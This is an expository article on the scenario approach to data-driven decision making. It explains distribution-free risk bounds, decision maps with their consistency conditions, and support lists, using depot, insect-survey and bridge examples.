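# The scenario approach to data-driven decision making: i.i.d. scenarios, decision maps and distribution-free guarantees

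## Deciding from observations when their distribution is unknown

The scenario approach is a method for making a decision from a list of past observations and for bounding, with the same observations, the probability that the decision fails in a new case. It grew out of control engineering and optimisation in the mid-2000s. *The scenario approach* (Campi, Carè and Garatti, 2021) lists brake actuators, river systems, share portfolios and automatic insulin dosing among its applications. In each of these problems, whether a design works depends on something uncertain, such as rainfall, prices or a patient's metabolism. Nobody can model it reliably, but people do have records of past observations.

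Each entry in the record is called a scenario. In business planning a scenario is an imagined future, but here it is usually something that happened and was measured. The theory's one assumption about scenarios is that they are independent draws from a single probability distribution, which the user need not know.

### The largest of a thousand demands

Suppose a planner must set the daily capacity of a delivery depot and knows the demand on N past days, say N = 1000. One simple rule is to set capacity equal to the largest recorded demand. A lower capacity would have fallen short on at least one of those days, and a higher one would cost more, though no recorded day needed it. How likely is tomorrow's demand to exceed the capacity set by this rule?

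Let δ_1, ..., δ_N be the demands and z_N the largest of them. Let ε be the probability of excess demand that the planner can tolerate, for instance 1%, and let q be the smallest capacity that a new demand exceeds with probability at most ε (the 1 − ε quantile of demand). The planner doesn't know q, because it depends on the unknown distribution. But if z_N is at least q, tomorrow's demand exceeds the capacity z_N with probability at most ε. This probability can therefore be greater than ε only if z_N is less than q, which happens only if all N demands are less than q.

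Suppose now that demand has a continuous distribution, meaning that no single value has positive probability. Then one demand falls below q with probability exactly 1 − ε. The days are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and the chance that all N demands fall below q is

(1 − ε)^N.

With N = 1000 and ε = 1% this comes to about 0.00004, or one chance in 23,000. The planner can also choose β, the acceptable chance of being wrong, and solve (1 − ε)^N = β for ε, which gives ε = 1 − β^(1/N). For N = 1000 and β = 10^-6, the bound is about 1.4%. Solving for N instead gives the number of days of data needed, which is 1375 for a bound of 1% at β = 10^-6 and 688 for the same bound at β = 10^-3. Making β a thousand times smaller therefore only roughly doubles the data needed.

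The derivation assumes that demands on different days are independent, which lets us multiply their probabilities, and that the recorded days and tomorrow share one distribution. It also assumes that demand is continuous, but nothing about its mean, its variance or how heavy its tail is. Continuity is needed only for the exact equality. If demand comes in whole crates, a single demand falls below q with probability at most 1 − ε, so (1 − ε)^N is an upper bound on the chance of failure and the planner's guarantee still holds.

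The shape of the demand distribution does not affect the risk of z_N, because that risk depends on where the largest observed demand ranks among all possible demands, and stretching or squeezing the scale of demand leaves every ranking unchanged. Suppose demand at one depot is spread evenly between 0 and 1000 crates, while at another a rare day brings a hundred times the usual load. The risk of the largest-demand rule has the same distribution at both depots, but the capacity differs, and the second depot may end up paying for an enormous building.

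This calculation is older than the scenario approach. The statistician Samuel Wilks found an equation for how many observations it takes before the extremes of a sample enclose a desired share of any continuous population. *Wilks tolerance limit sample sizes* turns that equation into a method for choosing sample sizes, which engineers still use with computer simulations. The documentation of OpenTURNS, a software library for uncertainty analysis, gives the standard case, in which the largest of 59 simulation results lies above the 95% quantile with 95% confidence. This is the same as the planner's calculation, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. The scenario approach extends the guarantee to decisions that are not the maximum of a list of numbers, such as a controller, a portfolio or a classifier, where there is no single quantile to reason about.

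### Scenarios, appropriateness and risk

That step requires definitions that do not mention demand or capacity. The symbol δ denotes the uncertain element of the problem, and Δ is the set of its possible values. A probability P assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each event, meaning each subset of Δ in a suitable collection D. The triple (Δ, D, P) is a probability space. A scenario δ_i is one observed instance of δ. The N scenarios are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) if each is drawn independently from P. Their joint probability is then a product of N factors, written P^N.

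Decisions come from a set Z, and the user chooses a requirement that each decision either meets or fails for each δ. A decision z is appropriate for δ if it meets the requirement when δ occurs, and Z_δ denotes the set of all decisions appropriate for δ. For the depot, Z_δ contains every capacity of at least δ. If serving 95% of a day's demand is enough, the planner can instead let Z_δ contain every capacity of at least 0.95δ. Setting capacity at 0.95 times the largest observed demand then gives exactly the same bound as before.

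The risk of a decision z is the probability that a new δ is one for which z is not appropriate:

V(z) = P{δ : z ∉ Z_δ}.

For the depot, V(z) is the probability that a new day's demand exceeds z. The planner's rule turns a list of any length into a capacity, and a rule of this kind must satisfy three consistency conditions before the general theory applies; taking the largest value satisfies them. For such a rule a guarantee has the form

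P^N{V(z_N) > ε} ≤ β.

The confidence parameter β is the accepted probability that the scenarios will lead to a decision whose risk exceeds the stated bound. The guarantee is distribution-free if it holds for every distribution P. Some writers prefer the word "agnostic", and *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) treats the two words as synonyms.

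### Risk concerns the next case, confidence concerns the sample

The guarantee contains two probabilities. The risk V(z_N) is the probability that a future day will overwhelm the depot's capacity, which is fixed once the depot is built. The confidence parameter β concerns the sample of a thousand days. A different thousand days would have produced a different maximum, and therefore a different capacity and risk, so V(z_N) is itself random.

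If a million planners each set a capacity from a separate thousand-day record drawn from the same distribution, each capacity will have its own risk. On average, about one planner will have had such a quiet thousand days that the risk exceeds 1.4%. For most of the others, it will be far below that.

Tomorrow's demand and the N recorded demands are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so each is equally likely to be the largest. Tomorrow's demand therefore exceeds all the recorded ones with probability 1/(N + 1), or about 0.1% for a thousand days. This figure is the risk averaged over all possible records, so it doesn't protect a planner who happens to have drawn an unlucky one. The bounds in the table below add that protection.

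| Days on record | Average risk | Bound on risk, β = 10^-3 | Bound on risk, β = 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.69% | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.010% | 0.069% | 0.14% |

Campi and his co-authors ran a simulation that illustrates both probabilities. Only an invasive test can measure the severity of a disease, but a simpler inspection gives a rough indication. From 100 patients with both measurements, a rule finds the narrowest band of constant width, centred on a straight line, that contains all 100 points. Doctors can then use the band to read off a range of likely severity for a new patient from the simple inspection alone. The risk of a band is the share of future patients who fall outside it. Because Campi and his colleagues chose the distribution themselves, they could calculate this risk exactly, which nobody could do with real patients. They repeated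 the exercise on 1000 new sets of 100 patients, and the risk never exceeded 11%. For any one set, the calculated probability of exceeding 11% is 0.00077. The corresponding probability for a depot planner with 100 days of data is 0.89^100, about ninety times smaller, because the planner tunes one number and the band has three.

They then changed the distribution. In the first set of simulations the true relation between the two measurements was curved, so a straight band fitted it badly and had to be wide. In the second the relation was straight and the band was much thinner. The risk had the same distribution in both, and Campi and colleagues report that this is true whenever the data distribution has a density. A poor guess about the shape of the relation therefore makes the band wider, which the user can see, but the statement about risk still holds. In problems more general than those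 like the band and the depot, the distribution of the risk does change with P, and the theory provides bounds that hold for every P.

### Assuming that a distribution exists, and knowing it

If the planner knew P, they would need no theory of scenarios, because they could calculate the 99% quantile and build to it. Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, studied when a problem with random data can be turned into a deterministic one in this way.

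In practice the planner would first estimate P. Suppose the recorded demand has a mean of 500 crates and a standard deviation of 100, and the planner fits a normal distribution, whose 99% quantile is about 733 crates. If demand actually follows a lognormal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, which is skewed to the right, it exceeds 733 crates on about 2.1% of days. That is about twice the intended risk, and the planner cannot see this from the calculation. A larger sample would estimate the mean and standard deviation more accurately but would not remove this error, which comes from the choice of distribution. Campi and colleagues call this route indirect because it passes through a model of the data, and they class the scenario approach among the direct methods, which go from the data to the decision.

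A user of the scenario approach still assumes that P exists and that the scenarios are i.i.d. draws from the distribution the decision will meet. Without some assumption connecting the recorded days to the coming ones, past observations would support no conclusion about new cases. The i.i.d. assumption excludes demand that climbs from year to year, for example, or storms that disturb several days in a row, and the bound can fail when the assumption does not hold. But it is far weaker than assuming a known formula for P.

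Engineers can also obtain scenarios by specifying a distribution P and sampling from it by computer, as is common in control design. Calafiore and Campi (2004) point out in *Uncertain convex programs* that P is then used both to draw the samples and to measure the risk. P need not describe how often each case occurs, since an engineer may use it to express how much each case matters. The engineer knows P here and uses scenarios only because the exact problem is too hard to solve. The same bound holds whether P is known or unknown, because it does not depend on P.

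### Why the decision does not reveal its own risk

Once the planner has applied the rule, they know the cost of the decision but not its risk. Suppose the largest observed demand was 870 crates, so the depot needs room for 870. That capacity fails on about 1.1% of days if demand is spread evenly between 0 and 880, and on 13% if it is spread evenly between 0 and 1000. *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization* (Garatti and Campi, 2019) explains that, in general, the user knows the cost as soon as they have solved the problem, but still cannot compute the risk V because it depends on the unknown distribution P.

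The planner also cannot judge the capacity's safety by counting failures on the recorded days. The rule chose a capacity that covers all of those days, so the count is zero whether or not the capacity is safe.

The usual remedy is to hold some data back for testing. A planner could set capacity from 500 days and test it on the other 500. If the test shows no failure, the planner can conclude, at β = 10^-6, that the risk is below about 2.7%. But the largest demand of all 1000 days is as likely to lie in the test half as in the design half, so there is an even chance of at least one test failure, which raises the bound. Using all 1000 days both to set capacity and to bound the risk gave 1.4%. Where a computer can generate scenarios easily, Calafiore and Campi recommend testing the solution on a fresh batch. Where each scenario is a patient or a year of river flow, new data are hard to get,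 and holding half back leaves far fewer scenarios for the design.

### The uncertain element can be anything

The depot example is untypical because demand is a single number. The definitions above require only that Δ be a set. Its elements need not be numbers or vectors, and there need not be a way to measure the distance between them. Garatti and Campi conclude that the idea of scenarios "covering" or filling up Δ has no meaning in this theory. A guarantee that depended on coverage would need more and more data as δ became more complicated, but the scenario guarantee does not.

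In ventricular fibrillation the heart's electrical activity is disorganised, and a defibrillator shock restores order in some patients but not in others. *Ventricular Defibrillation* (Garatti, 2017) applies a classifier named the Guaranteed Error Machine to patients who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital, with the aim of telling the two groups apart. It describes the results as promising but the work as still at an early stage. A scenario here is a patient's electrocardiogram, a curve over time, so Δ is an infinite-dimensional space of functions. No one has a credible probability distribution over all possible electrocardiograms. The method does not need one, because a scenario enters the calculation only through Z_δ, the set of decisions that are appropriate for it, and the user designs the decision space and can keep it simple. For the same reason, each δ in the depot planner's problem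 could be the complete log of a day, with every order, the weather and the state of the roads, and the bound would stay at 1.4% as long as the requirement concerns only total demand.

Garatti and Campi compare the scenario approach with distributionally robust optimisation, in which the user builds a set of plausible distributions over Δ and chooses a decision that performs well under all of them. Distributionally robust methods can handle expected costs, which Garatti and Campi's scenario theory does not cover, but they require a Δ simple enough to build such a set on. A space of electrocardiograms is probably too complex for this.

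### From chance constraints to decision maps

Tolerating failure up to a set probability goes back to 1959, when Abraham Charnes and William Cooper published *Chance-Constrained Programming*. In the mid-2000s, Calafiore and Campi replaced an uncertain convex problem's possibly infinite set of constraints with a random sample of N of them and proved explicit bounds on the risk of the solution. In 2008, Campi and Garatti's *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* gave the exact distribution of that risk for a class of convex problems and proved that it bounds the risk in all other convex problems. When the decision is a single number, this result reduces to the planner's (1 − ε)^N. From 2018 onwards, the same two researchers developed guarantees that depend on the complexity of the decision, meaning the number of scenarios that suffice to reproduce it, which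 the user can determine from the data. Garatti and Campi's general theory of decision maps does not require optimisation and covers any rule that meets the consistency conditions. In 2026, both Carè and colleagues and *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* extended it to decisions that users judge by more than one requirement.

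## The decision map and the three conditions it must meet

The depot planner's rule gives a capacity for any record, whether it covers three days or three thousand. The general theory describes every rule in this way, as a family of functions with one member for each length of list:

M_m : Δ^m → Z, for m = 0, 1, 2, ...

The set Δ^m contains all lists of m scenarios, and the map M_m turns each list into a decision z_m in the decision set Z. For the depot, M_m returns the largest of the m demands. M_0 acts on the empty list, so it returns the decision the planner would make with no data. For the depot, that decision is a capacity of zero, because with no recorded day there is no reason to build anything.

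Z can be any set the user chooses, and it needs no particular structure (Garatti and Campi, 2021, *The risk of making decisions from data*). Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018), in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, give the example of an insect survey. Biologists catch N insects and list their species. The decision is the list, and it is appropriate for a new insect if that insect's species is on it. The risk is the probability that the next insect's species is not on the list. M_0 is the empty list.

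### The conditions

Say that a scenario confirms a decision if the decision is appropriate for it, and contradicts the decision otherwise. Take any list of m scenarios, where m may be zero, and any n ≥ 1 further scenarios. Garatti and Campi (2024), in *Non-convex scenario optimization*, require the following of the map:

- Permutation invariance: reordering the list does not change the decision, so M_m(δ_{i_1}, ..., δ_{i_m}) = M_m(δ_1, ..., δ_m) for every permutation i_1, ..., i_m of 1, ..., m.
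- Confirmation under appropriateness: if z_m ∈ Z_δ for every one of the n new scenarios δ, then z_{m+n} = z_m.
- Responsiveness to inappropriateness: if z_m ∉ Z_δ for at least one of the n new scenarios δ, then z_{m+n} ≠ z_m.

The depot rule meets all three conditions. The largest demand does not depend on the order of the days. If the capacity is 870 crates, a new demand of 800 leaves it unchanged and a new demand of 900 raises it to 900. The species list meets the conditions for the same reasons.

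Garatti and Campi call all three conditions the consistency property, although the name strictly applies only to the last two. They introduced the conditions in their 2019 paper, and Carè and colleagues still use them unchanged.

None of the conditions requires the decision to be appropriate for the scenarios that produced it. Suppose the planner sets capacity at the second-largest recorded demand, accepting that the depot would have been too small on one recorded day. A new demand at or below that capacity leaves the second-largest demand unchanged. If a new demand is above it, both the new demand and the previous largest exceed the old capacity, so the second-largest demand rises. The rule therefore meets the conditions.

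This rule fails responsiveness when the two busiest days tie. If both had a demand of 870 crates, a new demand of 900 leaves the second-largest demand at 870. Such ties have probability zero when demand is continuous, and Garatti and Campi note that their results still hold if the conditions are met only with probability one. When demand comes in whole crates, the planner can restore responsiveness by making the number of recorded failures part of the decision.

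A list of fewer than two days has no second-largest demand, so M_0 and M_1 must be defined separately. One remedy is to let the decision for these short lists be the unordered data themselves and to treat it as inappropriate for every δ. Each new day then both contradicts the decision and changes it. Setting M_0 and M_1 to zero would not work, because a first day with any demand contradicts a capacity of zero and must therefore change the decision.

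### Why the guarantee needs the whole family

A planner with 1000 days on record will run only M_1000. The other maps in the family matter because the guarantee comes from comparing the decision from M_1000 with what the same rule would have given for a longer or shorter list of days.

Consider one more day. Confirmation and responsiveness together imply that adding δ to the list changes the decision exactly when z_N is not appropriate for δ. The risk is therefore the probability that the next scenario would change the decision:

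V(z_N) = P{δ : M_{N+1}(δ_1, ..., δ_N, δ) ≠ M_N(δ_1, ..., δ_N)}.

Because the scenarios are i.i.d., the last of N + 1 scenarios is as likely as any other to be one whose removal alone would change the decision. The risk after N scenarios, averaged over all possible records, is therefore the average number of such scenarios among N + 1, divided by N + 1. For the depot with continuous demand, that number is always one, which gives the earlier figure of 1/(N + 1). The argument also works when scenarios cannot be ranked. Removing an insect changes the species list only if it is the sole specimen of its species. If catches of 1001 insects contain five such specimens on average, the average risk after 1000 insects is 5/1001, or about 0.5%.

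A bound that holds with high confidence, and not just on average, uses the shorter lists. Suppose day 1 was the busiest. Then the full list gives the same capacity as day 1 alone, M_1(δ_1). That capacity does not depend on the other 999 days. If its risk exceeds ε, each of those days confirms it with probability below 1 − ε, and all of them do so with probability below (1 − ε)^999. Any of the 1000 days could have been the busiest, so the final capacity has a risk above ε with probability at most

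1000 (1 − ε)^999.

Setting this equal to 10^-6 gives an ε of about 2.1%. That is looser than the exact 1.4%, but the argument now uses only the fact that one scenario reproduces the decision, not the fact that demands are numbers. It also extends to decisions that take several scenarios to reproduce. Those scenarios form a support list when none of them can be dropped.

### The cheapest decision that fits every observation

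The largest-demand rule is a simple case of robust scenario optimisation. The user fixes a cost c(z) and picks the cheapest decision that is appropriate for every observed scenario:

minimise c(z) over z in Z, subject to z ∈ Z_{δ_1}, ..., z ∈ Z_{δ_m}.

With m = 0 there are no constraints, so M_0 is the decision that minimizes the objective over Z. The definition assumes that a minimizer exists for every list.

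Several decisions may share the lowest cost. Suppose the depot's cost depends only on its number of loading bays, with one bay for every 100 crates. If the largest demand was 870, every capacity from 870 to 900 costs the same. The map has to return one decision, so the user needs a tie-break rule, a ranking of all the decisions in Z that the user fixes in advance. Choosing the smallest capacity gives 870 and choosing the largest gives 900, which carries less risk at no extra cost. The user must not choose afresh for each list, because a confirming scenario could then change the decision. For example, the planner's software might return 880 for one list and 890 after one more day with a demand of 500. Campi and colleagues suggested in 2018 that when decisions are vectors the user can take the one with the smallest norm, and they count the tie-break rule as part of the map.

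With the tie-break fixed, we can prove in a few lines that this method is consistent. Let F_m be the set of decisions that are appropriate for all of δ_1, ..., δ_m.

Permutation invariance holds because F_m does not depend on the order of the constraints.

To verify confirmation, suppose z_m is appropriate for all n new scenarios, so z_m belongs to F_{m+n}. Adding constraints can only remove decisions, so F_{m+n} is contained in F_m. No decision in F_m has a lower cost than z_m, so no decision in F_{m+n} does either. Any decision in F_{m+n} with the same cost was also in F_m, where z_m ranked ahead of it. Therefore z_{m+n} = z_m.

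To show responsiveness, suppose z_m is inappropriate for some new scenario. Then z_m is not in F_{m+n}, but the new solution z_{m+n} is, so the two differ.

The proof doesn't use convexity, so Z can be a set of whole numbers and c can have many local minima. In a control example, Campi and colleagues steered a system with two state variables towards the origin in eight steps, where each input had to be a whole number from −5 to 5. That leaves 11^8, or about 214 million, possible input sequences. Each scenario was one version of the system's uncertain dynamics. A decision consisted of an input sequence and the size of a square around the origin, c was the size of the square, and a decision was appropriate for a scenario if the final state landed inside the square. The decision with the smallest square for 1000 simulated systems put all 1000 final states within 0.0257 of the origin on each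 axis. The sequence that was best for the average system scattered the final states too widely to be useful. A small change in the data can make a quite different sequence the best one, but the map still meets all three conditions.

*Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* extends the same reasoning to agents who each hold a private record of scenarios and impose their own requirement on a common decision. Each scenario is labelled with the requirement it belongs to, and confirms the decision if the decision meets that requirement. The decision must not depend on the order of scenarios within each agent's record. Robust optimisation over all the records together satisfies the extended conditions.

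### Rules that fail

Suppose the planner sets capacity at the average recorded demand. After days of 400 and 600 crates, the capacity is 500. A third day of 200 crates confirms that capacity, since 500 is more than enough, yet it changes the decision by lowering the average to 400. The rule also fails responsiveness. If the third and fourth days instead bring 800 and 200 crates, the day of 800 contradicts the capacity of 500, but the average of all four days is still 500. No theorem could guarantee this rule a low risk, because for any symmetric distribution of demand its risk approaches 50% as the record grows.

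A rule that sets capacity to the largest demand of the last 30 days depends on the order of the data, since swapping a busy old day with a quiet recent one can raise the capacity. It also breaks confirmation, because a quiet new day can push a busy one out of the window and lower the capacity. The rule would be consistent if the planner treated the 30 days as the entire data set, with N = 30, but the bound at β = 10^-6 would then be about 37%, compared with 1.4% for a thousand days. A planner who distrusts old days also probably suspects that demand is changing, which puts the i.i.d. assumption in doubt. Learning algorithms that process data one item at a time have a similar problem with order.

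For a non-convex problem, a numerical solver often stops at a decision that satisfies every scenario but is not optimal. Adding a scenario that this decision already satisfies may change the path of the search and therefore the answer. The proof above does not apply to such output, because it relies on z_m being the true optimum. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues, 2026) derives distribution-free guarantees that cover possibly sub-optimal solutions, for problems in which the uncertainty enters the constraints as an added term that does not involve the decision.

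### The 2018 assumption

Campi, Garatti and Ramponi's 2018 theory instead assumes that, for every m ≥ 1, the decision is appropriate for each of the m observed scenarios. This assumption does not directly restrict how the decision changes when new data arrive.

This is enough for the argument from shorter lists. If day 1 alone reproduces the final capacity, that capacity must be appropriate for the other 999 days, and the same bound on the probability follows. The 2018 theory therefore covers sub-optimal solvers, as long as their output fits the data. It also covers problems with no cost, where the user only wants a decision that satisfies every constraint and picks one by a fixed rule.

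One of the 2018 examples shows how far this reaches beyond the consistency conditions. A company must place service stations at customers' homes so that every customer lives within 1 km of a station, using as few stations as possible. If there are two customers and they live 1.5 km apart, each needs a station. A third customer then moves in halfway between them. The existing stations already serve the newcomer, so the new scenario confirms the plan. But a single station at the newcomer's home would now serve all three, so the plan changes. Each new customer adds a possible station site as well as a constraint, whereas no new options can appear when the user fixes Z in advance.

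The 2018 assumption excludes any rule that allows the decision to fail on an observed scenario. Examples are choosing the second-largest observed demand and relaxed optimisation, which adds a penalty for each violated constraint.

| Rule | Fits every observed scenario (2018) | Meets the three conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Largest recorded demand | Yes | Yes |
| Robust scenario optimisation, fixed tie-break | Yes | Yes |
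| Second-largest demand, continuous distribution | No | Yes |
| Fewest stations at customers' homes | Yes | No |
| Sub-optimal solver output that fits the data | Yes | Not in general |
| Average demand | No | No |
| Largest demand of the last 30 days | No | No |

The 2018 assumption leads to weaker bounds than the 2024 one. Campi and colleagues simulated the species problem with symbols instead of insects and found 11 distinct symbols in 1000 draws. At β = 10^-6, the 2018 theorem bounds the probability that the next symbol is new at 7.7%. Listing the distinct symbols is also a consistent rule, so the 2024 theorem applies too and gives a bound of about 4.0%.

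Garatti and Campi point out that the tighter bounds do not hold in general under the 2018 assumption alone. A related example in the 2018 paper's appendix draws random tangent lines to a circle and considers the points where they cross. Among the crossings that no tangent cuts off from the circle, it picks the one farthest from the centre. Two tangents always suffice to reproduce this decision. Yet in ten million simulated runs with ten tangents each, the risk exceeded a given level more often than the classical bound for convex problems with two variables allows. This happens because confirmation fails. When all the tangents touch the same half of the circle, a new tangent that does not cut off the chosen point can still create a crossing farther out, which changes the decision.

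### What the user may choose

The user chooses both the map and the meaning of "appropriate", and the conditions apply to the two together. Suppose the planner keeps the largest-demand rule but now wants 10% of spare room, so that a capacity is appropriate only if it is at least 1.1 times the demand. With a capacity of 870, a new demand of 850 would need 935 crates of room. The capacity is not appropriate for that demand, but the rule leaves it at 870, so responsiveness fails. Under the earlier 95% requirement, a capacity of 870 is appropriate for a new demand of 900, but the rule raises it to 900, so confirmation fails. The rule fits the requirement again if the planner multiplies the largest demand by 1.1 in the first case or by 0.95 in the second. If the rule cannot change, a method by Carè and colleagues can certify the stricter requirement separately. Their example is a controller that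 engineers design to be stable and then want to certify as stable with a margin.

Consistency alone does not make a rule useful. Suppose the planner calls a capacity appropriate only if it equals the day's demand exactly. If demand is continuous, each new day's demand differs from the average with probability one and therefore changes it, so the average-demand rule now meets the conditions. But every capacity then has a risk of 100%, and the theory's bound is also 100%.

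Any prior knowledge may guide the design of the decision map, including informal reasoning, second-hand information and even guesses. If it is wrong, the decision may be worse, but the evaluation of its risk stays correct, as it did for the straight band fitted to a curved relation. Campi, Carè and Garatti (2021), in *Data-Driven Decision-Making and the Scenario Approach*, call this the separation principle.

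Suppose the depot hires staff each morning and the planner believes that demand rises by 10 crates for every degree of temperature. A scenario is now a pair, the temperature T_i and the demand D_i. The planner sets the day's capacity at a + 10T and chooses the smallest a that would have sufficed on every recorded day, which is the largest value of D_i − 10T_i. This is the original calculation with D − 10T in place of demand, so with 1000 days the bound is again 1.4%. The bound is the same if demand rises by only 3 crates per degree, or falls as the temperature rises, though the planner then pays for idle staff on many days.

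The planner must choose the slope without looking at the 1000 days, or make the choice of slope part of the map. The planner can let the optimisation pick the slope and a together, which means tuning two numbers instead of one. Another option is to list a few candidate slopes beforehand, run the rule for each and choose among the results. Garatti and Campi did this in 2019 with 22 settings of a penalty parameter in a production-planning problem, and counted the chance of error as 22β instead of β. To keep the total at 10^-6 with 22 slopes, the planner must use a β of 10^-6/22 for each, which raises the bound from 1.4% to 1.7%.

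## Support lists: how many scenarios a decision depends on

A planner who sets capacity to the largest of 1000 recorded daily demands would get the same capacity from that one record alone. Other decisions depend on more of the data. The scenario approach measures this dependence by counting the scenarios that suffice to reproduce a decision. The smaller the count, the smaller the upper bound the user can then place on the decision's risk.

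### Support lists and complexity

Let M be a decision map and δ_1, ..., δ_N the observed scenarios. A support list is a sub-list δ_{i_1}, ..., δ_{i_k}, in its original order, that meets two conditions:

- It reproduces the decision, so M_k(δ_{i_1}, ..., δ_{i_k}) = M_N(δ_1, ..., δ_N).
- It is irreducible, which means that removing any scenario from it changes the decision.

The complexity s*_N is the length of the shortest support list. For the largest-demand rule it is 1, because the busiest day alone gives the same capacity. For the rule that builds for the second-largest demand it is 2, because the planner needs the two busiest days. It can also be 0. Suppose the site already has a building with room for 1000 crates, and the planner extends it only if demand exceeded that on a recorded day. If it never did, the planner would make the same decision with no data, so the shortest support list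 is empty.

A list of scenarios can have several support lists. In the insect survey, suppose the catch is an ant, a bee, another ant, a beetle and another bee. One insect of each species is enough to reproduce the species list, and there are four ways to pick one ant, one bee and one beetle. All four support lists have length 3, so the complexity is 3.

A support scenario is one whose removal alone changes the decision. In optimisation it is usually called a support constraint, because each scenario imposes a constraint. In the insect example, only the beetle is a support scenario, because there is a spare ant and a spare bee. The number of support scenarios can therefore be smaller than the complexity.

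The complexity is a statistic, meaning that anyone can calculate it from the data alone. The user only has to rerun the same rule on parts of the record, without knowing the distribution P, which is needed to calculate the risk.

Since the scenarios are random, the complexity is random too. Campi and Garatti (2016), in *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization*, drew 1000 random points with 100 coordinates each and computed the smallest sphere that contains them all. The decision has 101 variables (the radius and the coordinates of the centre), but only 28 points lay on the surface and determined the sphere. In 500 repetitions with new points, the number of such points was always between 20 and 43.

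### Removing one scenario at a time

Campi and colleagues give a simple greedy algorithm for finding a support list:

1. Compute the decision from the full list.
2. Remove the first scenario and recompute the decision.
3. If the decision is unchanged, discard that scenario for good. Otherwise put it back.
4. Do the same with each remaining scenario in turn, always starting from the current, shortened list.

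Suppose a lorry must cross a bridge as soon as it leaves the depot, and the bridge closes for part of each morning. The lorry should leave as early as possible from 6:00 onwards. A scenario is one day's closure, and a departure time is appropriate for it if the bridge is open at that time. The planner has records for four days and picks the earliest time at which the bridge was open on all of them, which is 8:00. The greedy algorithm then goes as follows.

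| Day | Bridge closed | Earliest departure without this day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5:30 to 7:10 | 8:00 | Discard |
| 2 | 5:45 to 6:40 | 6:00 | Keep |
| 3 | 6:30 to 7:05 | 6:40 | Keep |
| 4 | 6:55 to 8:00 | 7:05 | Keep |

The algorithm returns days 2, 3 and 4. This list is irreducible, but it isn't the shortest, because days 1 and 4 together also give 8:00. If the planner had tested day 1 last, the algorithm would have found the shorter list.

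For a consistent map, one pass is enough because a scenario the planner kept early on cannot become redundant after later removals. Suppose a sub-list L gives the same decision z as the full list. Every scenario outside L must confirm z, because if one contradicted it, responsiveness would force the full list to give a different decision. By confirmation, adding any of these scenarios to L leaves z unchanged, so every list between L and the full list also gives z. Now suppose a scenario in the final list were redundant. The final list without it would give z, and so would the longer list the planner tested by removing that scenario on its turn. This is a contradiction, since the planner kept the scenario because removing it changed the decision.

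For maps that are not consistent, Campi and colleagues advise repeating the pass until it removes no more scenarios. The remaining list can still be much longer than the shortest one. Consider the company that places as few service stations as possible at customers' homes, again with two customers 1.5 km apart and a third halfway between them. Suppose the middle customer has the smallest house and the company picks the largest house when several sites would do. With all three customers, the company puts one station at the middle house, the only single site that works. Without one of the outer customers, it would choose the other outer house, and without the middle customer it would need two stations. Removing any one customer changes the plan, so the algorithm keeps all three, even though the middle customer alone gives the same plan.

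### The cost of counting, and of counting too many

After solving the original problem, the user has to solve about N more, one for each scenario. These problems usually get smaller as the list shrinks. Finding the shortest list with certainty can take far longer. With 100 scenarios, testing every sub-list of up to five would require solving about 79 million problems.

In robust optimisation, a sub-list reproduces the decision if and only if its scenarios together rule out every decision ranked ahead of that one. For the lorry, the closures must together cover every moment from 6:00 until 8:00. The shortest support list is therefore the smallest collection of scenarios that rules out every decision ranked ahead. When the set of decisions is finite, finding this list is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard.

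The structure of some problems makes an exact answer easy to find. The planner can start with the closure in force at 6:00 that ends latest. Among the closures in force when it ends, the planner then takes the one that ends latest, and repeats this until the bridge is open. This gives days 1 and 4. Garatti and Campi scanned the constraints in a similar way to find the exact complexity in a non-convex problem with two variables and 400 scenarios. The complexity was between 1 and 9 in 500 runs.

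Users who cannot find the shortest support list can use a longer one. The bound on the risk rises with the length of the list, but the probability that the risk exceeds the bound is still at most β. Users may also run the greedy algorithm in several orders and use the shortest list it returns, since no support list is shorter than the complexity.

Overcounting makes the bound looser. *Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) presents a software toolbox for convex scenario problems and tests it on twelve benchmarks, all with β = 10^-6. Of the three benchmarks with 500 scenarios, two have complexity 1 and a risk bound of 4.0%, and the third has complexity 7 and a bound of 6.7%. A user who counted seven scenarios where one was enough would report 6.7% instead of 4.0%. Undercounting is dangerous because the stated bound may then be too low.

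### When there is more than one support list

A problem is non-degenerate if, for every list length, with probability one there is only one support list. Campi and Garatti give an equivalent condition, that the support scenarios alone reproduce the decision. When the condition holds, the complexity equals the number of support scenarios. When it fails, this count is too low.

The simplest case of degeneracy is a repeated scenario. Suppose demand comes in whole crates and the two busiest days both had a demand of 870. Either day alone reproduces the capacity, so there are two support lists of length 1, and the complexity is 1. But removing just one of the days leaves the capacity unchanged, so neither is a support scenario, and counting support scenarios would give 0. The greedy algorithm correctly gives 1 because it permanently discards the first of the two days, which makes the second necessary.

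Degeneracy also arises when three constraint boundaries meet at one point. Choose x between −1 and 1, and y as small as possible, subject to

y ≥ −x, y ≥ x and y ≥ 2x.

The solution is x = 0, y = 0, where all three lines cross. Removing the first constraint moves the solution to x = −1, y = −1. Removing only the second or only the third leaves it unchanged. The first constraint together with either of the others forms a support list, so the complexity is 2, although only the first is a support constraint. If the third line moves slightly up or down, only one support list remains.

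### Why convexity matters

A constraint is active if the solution lies on its boundary. In a convex problem, an inactive constraint is never a support constraint. To see why, suppose that removing an inactive constraint allowed a better decision w. The solution z has some slack in that constraint, so a short move from z towards w would not violate it. By convexity, the other constraints would still hold and the cost would be lower, so z could not have been optimal.

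In a convex problem, every scenario in a support list is therefore active. A second support list requires another boundary to pass exactly through the solution that the first list determines. This usually has probability zero if the positions of the boundaries vary continuously. Degeneracy still occurs in practice, and the Scen-Opt toolbox flagged two of its twelve convex benchmarks as degenerate.

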